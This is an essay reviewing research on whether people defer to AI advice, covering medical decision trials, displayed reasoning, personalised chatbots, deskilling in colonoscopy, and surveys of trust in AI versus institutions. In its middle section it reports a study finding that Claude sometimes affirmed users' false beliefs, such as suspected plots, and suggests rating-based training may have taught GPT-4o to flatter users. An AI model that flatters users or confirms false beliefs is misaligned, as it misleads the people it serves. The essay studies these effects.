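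Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors who got bad advice would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion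 was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

These numbers can also support deferring to the AI. They imply that on the last 40 mammograms the least experienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and the most experienced about 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The least experienced radiologists accepted most of the bad suggestions and also rejected some good ones.

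Doctors can also do worse by deferring too little to AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) studied 50 doctors, randomly giving some access to a language model while the rest used only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. The doctors with access got little from a tool that was better at the task than they were, perhaps because they asked it the wrong questions or dismissed good answers. This is the best evidence here for the view that people should defer more.

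Evidence from real consultations is also less alarming than the results with planted errors. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, researchers checked whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. They couldn't reliably tell from the notes which doctors had the chatbot's help. But copying would be hard to detect this way if the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed.

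Patients have much less to check an answer against. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes experiments by Shruthi Shekar and colleagues in which members of the public rated answers to medical questions. Participants found AI answers that doctors had judged inaccurate about as trustworthy as answers written by doctors, and many said they would follow the inaccurate advice. The AI was GPT-3, a very old model now, and participants only said what they would do. A newer model would make fewer of these mistakes, but patients would find the remaining ones no easier to spot.

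### Does it help to see the reasoning?

Many assistants now show their reasoning steps, or a summary of them, before they answer. In principle, this lets users look for mistakes. But the steps may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer, and they can make the model look more careful than it was.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people decide which job candidates to hire. In the second half of the experiment, participants knew how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have this information. Like the knee patient who hasn't told her assistant that she lays tiles for a living, they knew something relevant that the AI didn't. Each participant made a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation.

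Participants who saw no reasoning from the AI ended up agreeing with it 77% of the time, while those who saw short or long reasoning agreed about 81% or 82% of the time. Knowing about personality raised accuracy by 18 points in the group that saw no reasoning and by 15 or 16 points in the two groups that did. Seeing the reasoning therefore kept people from using some of what they knew, but they still used most of it.

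Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve and asked them to judge whether an AI's answers were right. Half of the answers were wrong. The paper concludes that reasoning steps make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct, but in its data the steps mostly increased acceptance of right answers. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones, while those who also saw the full reasoning steps accepted 76% and about 55%. An explanation written afterwards to defend the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers more, to about 58%. Arguments for and against the answer lowered it to about 47%. With only 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could be chance.

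Both experiments measured whether people agreed with the AI, not whether they saw it as an authority. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) suggest how agreement and authority might be connected. They argue that visible steps make a system seem able to think, and therefore like something people could defer to. On their account, people actually defer if they also believe the system knows more than they do. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the paper doesn't test it. Lack and colleagues want developers to stop asking models to give users reasons at all, which seems premature because the full steps in Palod's experiment may have helped people recognise right answers.

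### How often the AI is right

Most of these experiments used an AI that was wrong far more often than a good assistant would be, because researchers need many errors to test whether people catch them. The resulting harm is therefore weak evidence about whether it is wise to rely on a system that is usually correct.

In Shaw and Nave's first study, participants got 71% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, compared with 46% when they worked alone. If the chatbot was right half the time, they would average about 51% with it, so it probably helped overall. If people behaved the same way, access to it would help as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. For the participants who received pay and feedback in the third study, who were better at the puzzles, that threshold is about 53%.

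If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time, participants who used it the same way would have got about 69% of the puzzles right, while someone who copied every answer would have got 95%. With an assistant that good, people would make far more mistakes by ignoring it than by trusting it too much.

Those sums assume that people would check a better chatbot just as often, but they probably wouldn't. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier work on automation in which people scrutinised a system less as they came to trust it. The experiments may therefore overestimate both how often a good assistant would mislead people and how often people would check its answers. The experiments also leave open whether these effects are specific to AI. Of those described above that used planted errors or slanted advice, only the first moral-advice study compared the AI with a human adviser giving the same advice,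 and it found no difference between advice labelled as coming from an AI and advice labelled as coming from a human.

A better experiment would vary how often the AI was right, from half the time to 99 times in 100, on questions that participants knew something about. Some people would work alone, and others would get the same answers from a human expert. The AI would be weak on one recognisable kind of question, and participants would get enough feedback to notice. They would be free to look things up or ask somebody else, and the researchers would record whether they did.

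If people followed a poor AI as readily as an excellent one, that would be strong evidence that they hand over judgement by default. If they followed the better one more and overrode it mainly where it was weak, they would be deferring in roughly the way Lange recommends. If they kept consulting other sources even when the AI was nearly always right, that would be good reason to think people will keep final authority over what they believe and choose. The experiment would have to run for weeks, because a twenty-minute session gives participants little time to stop doubting a chatbot.

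## Does reliance grow with repeated use and personalisation?

The knee patient stopped asking other people only after the assistant had given her a run of good answers and had a lot of information about her. To find out how common this is, researchers have to follow the same people over days or months, and few have.

### Acting on advice weeks later

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the British population. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Each participant picked health, careers or relationships and answered questions about a problem in that area. The researchers then randomly assigned most of them to discuss the problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and a control group to discuss a hobby. They also varied whether GPT-4o's instructions stressed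 safety, asked for concrete steps or included the participant's personal details. Two to three weeks later, they asked participants whether they had followed the advice.

Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Personal details were the only variation that reliably changed the share, raising it from 73.6% to 77.7%.

More surprisingly, three in five people in the control group, who had only chatted about a hobby, also said they followed GPT-4o's advice. Many people may therefore be willing to try almost any reasonable suggestion. GPT-4o also gave less advice in the hobby conversations, which could explain part of the gap between the groups. People can also follow advice without deferring to it. For example, a woman who already meant to see a physiotherapist can truthfully say she followed the advice to see one. Nobody in the trial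 got advice from a person, so it can't show whether a friend would have had more or less influence.

People also seemed willing to follow advice when a lot depended on it. The researchers had a language model rate the main advice in each conversation by how much it mattered, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. People followed advice with high ratings more than 60% of the time. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the stakes. This goes a little further than their data, because the best estimate was that people followed advice less often as the stakes rose, and the uncertainty range only just included no change. Most of the problems were also fairly minor. People with the most severe problems followed the advice least often, though 62% still did.

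Treating high-stakes advice like any other is a mistake only if the advice is unreliable, and GPT-4o's advice seems to have been mostly safe. The researchers judged that 0.09% of its messages might have been harmful, and a filter stopped those before anyone read them. But the advice didn't help people much. Those who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who discussed a hobby, and by the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed advice reported more improvement in well-being than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies.

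Anyone who wants people to defer to AI because it is a better judge would hope for more than that. Still, one 20-minute conversation is little exposure, and a well-being questionnaire can't measure whether someone was right to leave her job.

The trial provides only weak evidence that reliance grows with repeated use. Experienced chatbot users were somewhat more likely to follow the advice, but practice may have made them more trusting, or people who find AI advice useful may use it more. The trial also relied on participants' own reports of what they did. Some may have misremembered, or said yes because they thought the researchers wanted that answer.

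### Five days with the same chatbot

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot started afresh each day. For another, it had summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about the person's personality, values, habits and recent life events.

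Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to rate it as more competent and useful. Their willingness to act on what it told them rose by a third to half a point on a seven-point scale. Neither memory nor a profile detectably affected how close people felt to the chatbot or how competent they thought it was, so repeated use seems to have mattered more than personalisation.

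Every participant used a chatbot, though, so we don't know how people's answers would have changed without one. The topics also varied from day to day. In one session people described an ideal relationship, and in another they planned a difficult conversation with a particular person. The second topic may produce more usable advice on its own.

The researchers tested for overreliance separately. After the last conversation, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They believed they would earn ten cents for each physically possible use, and a $2 bonus if all their uses were possible. They could open a box of 20 AI suggestions, half of which the researchers had chosen because they were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than people who hadn't. The memory group may have accepted slightly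 more of the possible ones.

This result is mildly reassuring about personalisation, but it isn't evidence about repeated use, because participants took the test only once, on the fifth day. Thinking of uses for a paperclip is also very different from making a personal decision, such as whether to forgive a sister. At least one of the uses treated as impossible does work, since a magnetised paperclip makes a passable compass needle.

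Before and after the five days, participants also rated how comfortable they would be asking an acquaintance, a friend, an expert or a chatbot about a personal problem. By the end they were most comfortable with the chatbot. Their comfort with acquaintances, friends and experts had fallen, except that comfort with friends and experts held steady in the group whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile.

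This matters because the knee patient's sister and doctor can correct the assistant only if she still talks to them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that remembers yesterday's conversation feels more like a person than one that draws on a stored profile, and so replaces people more easily. But comfort also fell among people whose chatbot remembered nothing. Another possibility is that spending several days on old hurts and difficult conversations makes people warier of confiding in anyone. A group that discussed the same topics with a human adviser would have helped to separate these explanations.

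### Why the trials disagree about personalisation

Personal details made people in the British trial slightly more likely to follow advice. In the Google DeepMind trial, people with a personalised chatbot were at first less willing to act on its advice, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. The gap roughly halved over the five days for people whose chatbot had a profile.

On the first day, the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember. It differed from the ordinary chatbot only in its instructions, which told it to personalise its answers. Akbulut and colleagues think people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have got used to it, but this can't fully explain the early reluctance. They acknowledge in a footnote that the wording of the instructions may explain the difference between the groups, in which case the reluctance had little to do with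 personal information.

The trials also gave the assistants different kinds of information. GPT-4o had each participant's answers to 16 questions about the area of life she wanted help with, while the Google DeepMind profiles covered almost everything else about a person, including diet, politics and hobbies. Knowing that a woman's mother-in-law lives next door can help an assistant advise her about setting boundaries, but knowing about the woman's diet doesn't. The outcome measures differed too. In one trial, participants reported weeks later what they had done, and in the other they said what they would do that day. These measures could give different results because advice that seems presumptuous at first can still turn out to be useful.

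Chance is another possible explanation. A trial needs about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% probability of detecting a rise from 73.6% to 77.7%, and Luettgau and colleagues had fewer than 1,000. Their range of uncertainty runs from almost no effect to a rise of about eight percentage points.

If the effect is real, people may have followed personalised advice more often because it suited them better, which would be reasonable. Neither trial tested whether personalisation makes people more likely to follow advice that is wrong for them. Luettgau and colleagues point out that commercial assistants can draw on tens or hundreds of past conversations, so the effect could be larger outside the laboratory.

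Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues in which access to past conversations made people see an AI more as a friend than as a tool, though they didn't like it any better.

### Signs of dependence in real conversations

People may behave differently when nobody is paying them to talk. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. Their two outside co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

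Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the land is only degraded scrub, which they call reality distortion. It might press her into putting jobs above wildlife when that isn't what she values (value judgement distortion), or write her a public comment that doesn't express her views (action distortion). Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone really values, so the study mostly measured whether a conversation could easily have led to each kind of distortion.

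To protect privacy, the researchers used software that summarises groups of similar conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its grades were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, a fairly lenient test on a four-step scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 conversations. Rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. For software development, which made up around 40% of all use, the figure was below 1%.

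When Claude distorted reality, it usually did so by agreeing with a user, such as by telling her that she was right about a plot against her or about what her boyfriend was secretly thinking. It made things up much less often. In some conversations about relationships, users repeatedly asked Claude what to say and then seemed to send its wording unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for "authority projection," in which a user treats Claude as a superior or definitive guide. In mild cases, a user might call Claude the expert on a subject, and in moderate ones, say that it knows better than they do. In severe cases, some users called Claude "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions. Most of the flagged users treated Claude as a mentor or adviser. Authority projection was rarer than signs of serious user distress, but conversations containing it were more likely to show evidence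 of actual harm. The grading was sometimes wrong, because it also flagged users who wanted Claude to call them master.

This is the closest anyone has come to counting people who treat an assistant as an authority, but it probably misses the most ordinary cases. The knee patient stopped asking anyone else, which wouldn't appear in the transcript, and she never told her assistant that it knew better than she did.

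Sharma and colleagues regard deference as harmful only when it leaves a person with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit her own values. Children often rightly defer to their parents, and patients to their doctors. But this test covers only the outcome for each individual. If an assistant gave everyone accurate beliefs and nobody could check it, everyone would count as empowered even though the assistant would be a final authority.

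The researchers found signs that some users had already been harmed. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users regretted something they had done with Claude's help, such as sending a message it had drafted. Summaries of these conversations include the phrase "it wasn't me." These rates probably understate the harm, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so. Most users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs showed no regret.

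### A rise over the year

Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers studied change over time using a different dataset of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May, but the increase took several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the only cause. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. The mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people have a reason to complain about bad code, and emotional conversations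 make up a larger share of those rated.

Sharma and colleagues can't tell which of these explanations is right. They also studied individual conversations and didn't follow users over time, so the trend isn't evidence that any particular user came to rely on Claude more. Other companies' assistants behave differently and attract different users, so their rates could be higher or lower.

### Do users like being steered?

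Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. Approval was also above average when users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had come to regret an action. People seem to object once they notice the harm, which those with false beliefs usually haven't done.

These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a reply that encouraged them to use their own judgement. Still, training a model on such ratings might teach it to make more decisions for users, just as similar ratings may have taught GPT-4o to flatter them.

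Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model, which they call a preference model, has the same bias. They had Claude write conversations in which a user invites the assistant to take over, for example by asking it what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to produce a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers picked the reply that the preference model scored highest, first from a few replies and then from progressively more. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, the highest-scoring reply would be disempowering more often as the number of replies grew.

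The share of disempowering replies hardly changed. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it didn't show the bias found in the users' ratings. But it didn't discourage disempowering replies either, so training with it alone probably wouldn't remove them. The measurement was also rough. The grading model sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added that the user knew best, and it is doubtful that such a sentence makes anyone think harder.

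### Losing the skill to check

Sharma and colleagues don't think losing a skill is always a problem. Most people can't navigate by the stars now that they have GPS, but they still get where they want to go. The skills people need to catch an assistant's mistakes matter more here.

Short experiments mostly find that AI help does some harm to people's later unaided work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* describes randomised experiments with 1,222 people, in which those given 10 to 15 minutes of AI help with maths or reading then did worse and gave up more easily on their own. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. When AI help cost less, people asked for it more, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. Their later performance depended more on how much they still reasoned for themselves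 than on how often they asked for help. These effects appeared within a short experiment and might fade just as quickly.

Longer studies have had conflicting results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study lasting several weeks in which people did better with AI help but did worse and worse on new items straight after using it. The paper also cites work in which Karny and colleagues detected neither a later loss of skill nor lasting learning.

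The best evidence on working professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of Polish doctors before and after they began using such software routinely. In colonoscopies done without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous polyp, 28.4% of the time before the change and 22.4% of the time after it.

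The study was a simple before-and-after comparison. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), critics noted that the patients differed between the two periods, that only 19 doctors took part and that the study didn't report how long they spent looking for adenomas. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become less skilled.

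Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics for longer. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
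|---|---|---|---|
| **Less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group was detectably better or worse than at the start. Six doctors found polyps less often than before, five more often, and two about as often.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when Budzyń's team measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after a while without AI. If so, doctors at a clinic that gave up its software could regain their skills, at least if they had first learned to work without it.

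The Norwegian trial may also have been too small to detect a loss. The range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors' detection rate extends down to about 23%, which would mean a fall nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies each in the final phase.

### What a longer study would need

Comparing doctors with their earlier selves doesn't account for what they would have learned anyway. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a measure that does, the skilling effect (λₜ). It is how well people decide without AI at time *t*, after using it repeatedly, minus how well they would have decided by then if they had never used it. A negative value means that using AI has left them less skilled than they would have been without it.

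The less experienced Norwegian doctors improved from 31.9% to 36.3%. If practice alone would have taken them to 40%, λₜ would be about −4 percentage points, and using AI would have slowed their improvement. If practice alone would have taken them only to 34%, λₜ would be about +2 points, and they would have learned something from using AI. Telling which is closer to the truth requires a comparison with similar doctors who never had the software.

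Research on personal advice needs the same comparison. Researchers could recruit several thousand people who seldom use AI assistants, give a random half of them free access for a year, and turn on memory for half of that group. The study should include assistants from several companies. With participants' permission, researchers could check records of medical appointments and browsing, rather than rely on participants' recollections, to see whether people still consulted a doctor or looked things up. Every few months, they could plant harmless factual errors in the assistants' answers and see how many people caught them.

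If people with access to the assistant consulted others less but caught its errors as well as they did at the start, they would probably be saving time on questions it answers reliably. If they caught fewer errors each time and also stopped asking other people, they would be losing both ways of finding out that the assistant was wrong.

Companies could do part of this sooner by checking whether the same users question answers less after months of use, but they can't observe what those users would have done without an assistant. Researchers would struggle to measure that too, because many participants in the group without free access would probably sign up on their own.

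## Is trust moving from institutions to AI systems?

Much of the evidence that people are transferring their trust from institutions to AI comes from one non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public opinion on AI. In its regular Global Dialogues, about a thousand people from some 70 countries answer questions online and vote on each other's answers. Its summary of the 2025 results, *How the World Lives with AI*, reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* repeated the figure in August 2026.

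### Where the 58% comes from

Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives the original result from the fourth Global Dialogue in May 2025: 58% of participants said they trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% said the same of elected officials. The Project doesn't seem to have asked anyone which of the two they trusted more. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports the same numbers and calls the comparison "apples-to-oranges."

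Participants answered separate questions about their chatbot and officials, so the share who trusted the chatbot but not the officials could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot, to 58%, if nobody trusted both. Some people who trust both, or neither, will still prefer one.

*Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its year, reports the 58% as agreement with a different claim, that AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than local elected representatives. The Project's other publications report 37% or 38% agreement with almost the same statement. The word "local" is unlikely to explain a difference of about twenty points, so the review probably matches the 58% to the wrong claim.

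Some accounts have also overstated the smaller figure. Fewer than four in ten people agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives, yet the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* says "the global public consistently reported" this view. Schmidt and Sorota used the same surveys in *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, a *New York Times* essay prompted by Albania's appointment of an AI minister. They wrote that "people believed" chatbots could make better decisions, in a passage reproduced on the blog *Tales from the Attic* (2025).

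The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that 50% trust their chatbot to act in their best interest. According to a footnote, the findings combine three rounds held between March and August 2025. Zarinah Agnew, the Project's research director, puts trust in chatbots at 56.6%. The 50% and the 58% both come from the question about best interests, so neither is the share of people who would rather have AI make decisions.

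The participants aren't typical of the world's population. They join through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and two-thirds of those in the ninth round were under 35. In its account of that round, the Collective Intelligence Project says the survey is not a nationally representative poll, although its summary of 2025 describes "a representative sample of the globe." About 43% of its 2025 participants used AI for emotional support at least weekly. Fortune's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming spiritual advisers for millions, data shows* (2026) cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about one in ten American adults reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice. The questions and countries differ, but a gap this large suggests that the Project's participants are unusually keen users of AI.

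### Four kinds of trust

A woman might trust ChatGPT, distrust OpenAI, dislike her tax office using AI, and refuse to let AI decide whether she gets a benefit. Headlines tend to call all of these "trust in AI." The table gives one survey result for each. The result on government comes from the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), which reports a 2025 survey across the organisation's mostly rich member countries. The others come from the Global Dialogues.

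| Kind of trust | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **In the tool** | They trust AI chatbots to act in their best interests | 57% |
| **In its maker** | They trust AI companies to do what is right | 35% |
| **In AI used by government** | They are confident that agencies using AI will treat people fairly | 35% |
| **Willingness to let it decide** | They would most like an AI to make community decisions for them | 4% |

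The gap in trust between chatbots and their makers is partly due to wording. "Do what is right" is a harder test than "act in your best interests," because a company can look after its customers and still do wrong by its workers or competitors. But 37% of participants distrusted AI companies and only 16% distrusted chatbots, a difference that seems too big for wording alone to explain. It is strange to trust a chatbot more than the company that decides how it behaves and can change it at any time.

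The 36.6% who agreed in the ninth round that AI could make better decisions than their representatives don't fit neatly into any row. They think AI might be more competent or fairer than politicians, which is a low bar for some of them, but they aren't saying they want it in charge. When asked how they would most like community decisions handled, only 3.7% of people chose an AI deciding on their behalf. Another 8.4% chose a human deciding on their behalf, so people seem reluctant to hand these decisions to anyone. About half wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves.

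The researchers also asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. These results count against the view that people will hand over power once they accept that AI is the better judge, and are much what Estlund would have expected.

They were more willing to delegate smaller tasks to an AI. Nearly a third would be comfortable having it generate their arguments, and about a quarter would let it represent those arguments, but fewer than a tenth would send it to a meeting in their place.

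Wanting an AI's help with a decision is easy to confuse with wanting the AI to make it. CleanTechnica, for example, took a preference for AI help with decisions about local services to mean that people would let an AI set tax policy and issue building permits. But help can still matter a great deal, because someone who learns about a proposed bypass only from an AI's summary has nothing to compare it with when she casts her own vote.

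### AI in the hands of government

The OECD asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI in the future would achieve each of six outcomes. It counted answers of 6 to 10, on a scale from 0 to 10, as confident. The largest group, 35% of people, was confident in none of the six outcomes, and another 22% were confident in five or six.

More people expected efficiency from AI in government than expected fairness. Some 43% were confident that AI would bring services better suited to individuals and 42% that it would lower costs, compared with 34% who were confident that agencies would be open about how they use AI and 32% that personal information would be protected. The public split almost evenly on whether humans would keep oversight and the final decision in critical areas, with 37% confident and 36% not. Most of the rest were neutral or didn't know, which is reasonable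 when few people have knowingly dealt with an AI system in a government office.

The OECD found that people who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI than people who distrusted it. If people who had given up on government were turning to AI instead, you might expect the reverse. Someone who thinks the benefits office is unfair probably expects it to use AI unfairly too. She might still trust the chatbot on her own phone, but the OECD didn't ask about that.

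The pattern doesn't hold between countries. Over 40% of people in Norway and Estonia had little confidence in government AI, even though Estonia is well known for its digital public services.

### News

News is one of the clearer places where AI could take over from an institution, because people who get their news from a chatbot let it choose and summarise what journalists have written. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its *Digital News Report*, found that the share of people who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Only 1% called AI their main source of news.

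In a survey, 20% of the public trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among everyone else. The survey data don't show whether using a chatbot makes people trust it or whether people who already trust it are more likely to start using it. The heaviest users also follow the news closely, which suggests that many are adding a chatbot to their other sources rather than replacing them.

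Roughly two in five people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. The report gives lower figures, 4% for chatbots compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media, because they are shares of everyone surveyed in 27 countries and territories, and only 9% of those people use chatbots for news. Chatbot users may remember being more careful than they were. Still, they were more likely than users of search or social media to say they clicked to verify the news or find out about its source.

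A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news source is, so one answer can affect many later beliefs.

Voters are warier, at least in the Netherlands. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (de León, Votta and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that asked over 1,000 Dutch citizens how likely they were to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. About 77% said it was unlikely and 13% were unsure, which leaves about one in ten who thought it likely.

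### Relying on AI without trusting it

More employees use AI at work than say they trust it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. Overall, 58% of employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly and 53% trusted it for work. In most North American and European countries, about half used it regularly and between 40% and 48% trusted it. The survey measured trust partly by whether people relied on AI's output to inform decisions, so the two measures overlap and the real gap could be wider.

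One reason is that people don't always choose to use AI. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, notes that about 10% of Americans say they get news from chatbots, but 60% read the AI-generated summaries that appear with search results. Someone who never asks a chatbot about politics can still read an AI's answer at the top of their search results.

Whom people ask also depends on how long it takes to get an answer. Suppose the knee patient thinks her assistant is right 70% of the time and her doctor 90%, so she trusts the doctor more. If seeing the doctor takes half a day off work and the assistant answers in ten seconds, she will ask the doctor only when the extra 20 percentage points of accuracy are worth half a day. If the clinic then cuts its hours, she will ask the assistant more often without trusting it any more than before.

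Surveys also measure trust in AI in general, but in daily life people decide whether to accept a particular answer. This may be why participants in the 12-country study of moral advice were swayed by AI advisers even though they said they trusted them less than human ones. A nurse may tell a pollster that she doesn't trust AI and later accept a dosage calculation from it that looks sensible.

Trust surveys are a poor guide to whether AI systems are becoming final authorities. Doctors who distrust their clinic's AI software may still follow it when forty patients are waiting. A patient who trusts her AI assistant completely may trust her surgeon just as much.

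### Moral and religious advice

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that religious people ask chatbots what is right more often than other people do. This is surprising because churches have long told people how to live, and their leaders have been among the most vocal critics of relying on AI for guidance.

Zheng and her colleagues surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. They asked "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?", with answers from 1 for never to 7 for once a day or more. They used the same scale to measure religious practice, asking how often people prayed and attended services. People who practiced more also sought moral advice from AI more often, with a correlation of 0.31 in March and 0.33 in September. Religious practice therefore accounted for about a tenth of the variation in seeking AI advice.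 After adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics, each extra point of religious practice was associated with a score 0.3 points higher on the AI advice question.

The main reason seems to be that religious people seek moral advice more often in general. The researchers also recorded how often participants consulted 13 sources other than AI and explicitly religious ones. In their statistical model, this general habit accounted for about 72% of the link in the first study and 45% in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted authorities on moral questions accounted for a little over a fifth in both studies.

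The evidence for that second route is weaker than it looks. In the later study, religious practice no longer clearly predicted seeing chatbots as moral authorities once the researchers adjusted for age, politics and the other background factors. The surveys also can't establish cause and effect. Because the questions about frequency used the same seven-point scale, a participant who tends to pick high numbers would appear to pray often, ask friends often and ask chatbots often.

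The main explanation, if right, is fairly reassuring, because a person who asks her priest, her sister and a chatbot about a dying parent is using the chatbot as one adviser among several. The link between religious practice and asking AI was also stronger among people with good access to other sources of moral advice, which doesn't fit well with the idea that religious people turn to chatbots because they have nobody else to ask.

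Religious people may use chatbots for advice and still dislike AI. *God or the Machine* (2026) reports that higher religiosity was associated with more negative attitudes to AI in surveys of 1,021 people in Chile and 411 religious Americans. This doesn't contradict the results of Zheng and colleagues, who asked about advice, because these surveys measured anxiety and threat.

Similar doubts appear in research by Barna, an American firm that studies religion. Christianity Daily reports that Barna surveyed 1,514 American adults in November 2025 and that 30% agreed that spiritual advice from AI "is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor." Among practising Christians, 34% agreed. An atheist who trusts neither could also agree, so the result for all adults is weak evidence of how many people trust AI for spiritual advice. The answers from practising Christians are more informative. Christianity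 Daily's *Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI for Spiritual Growth* reports that 48% of them trusted AI to help them grow spiritually. Yet in Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*, 83% worried that AI would misinterpret scripture and 72% that it would replace pastors or other spiritual leaders.

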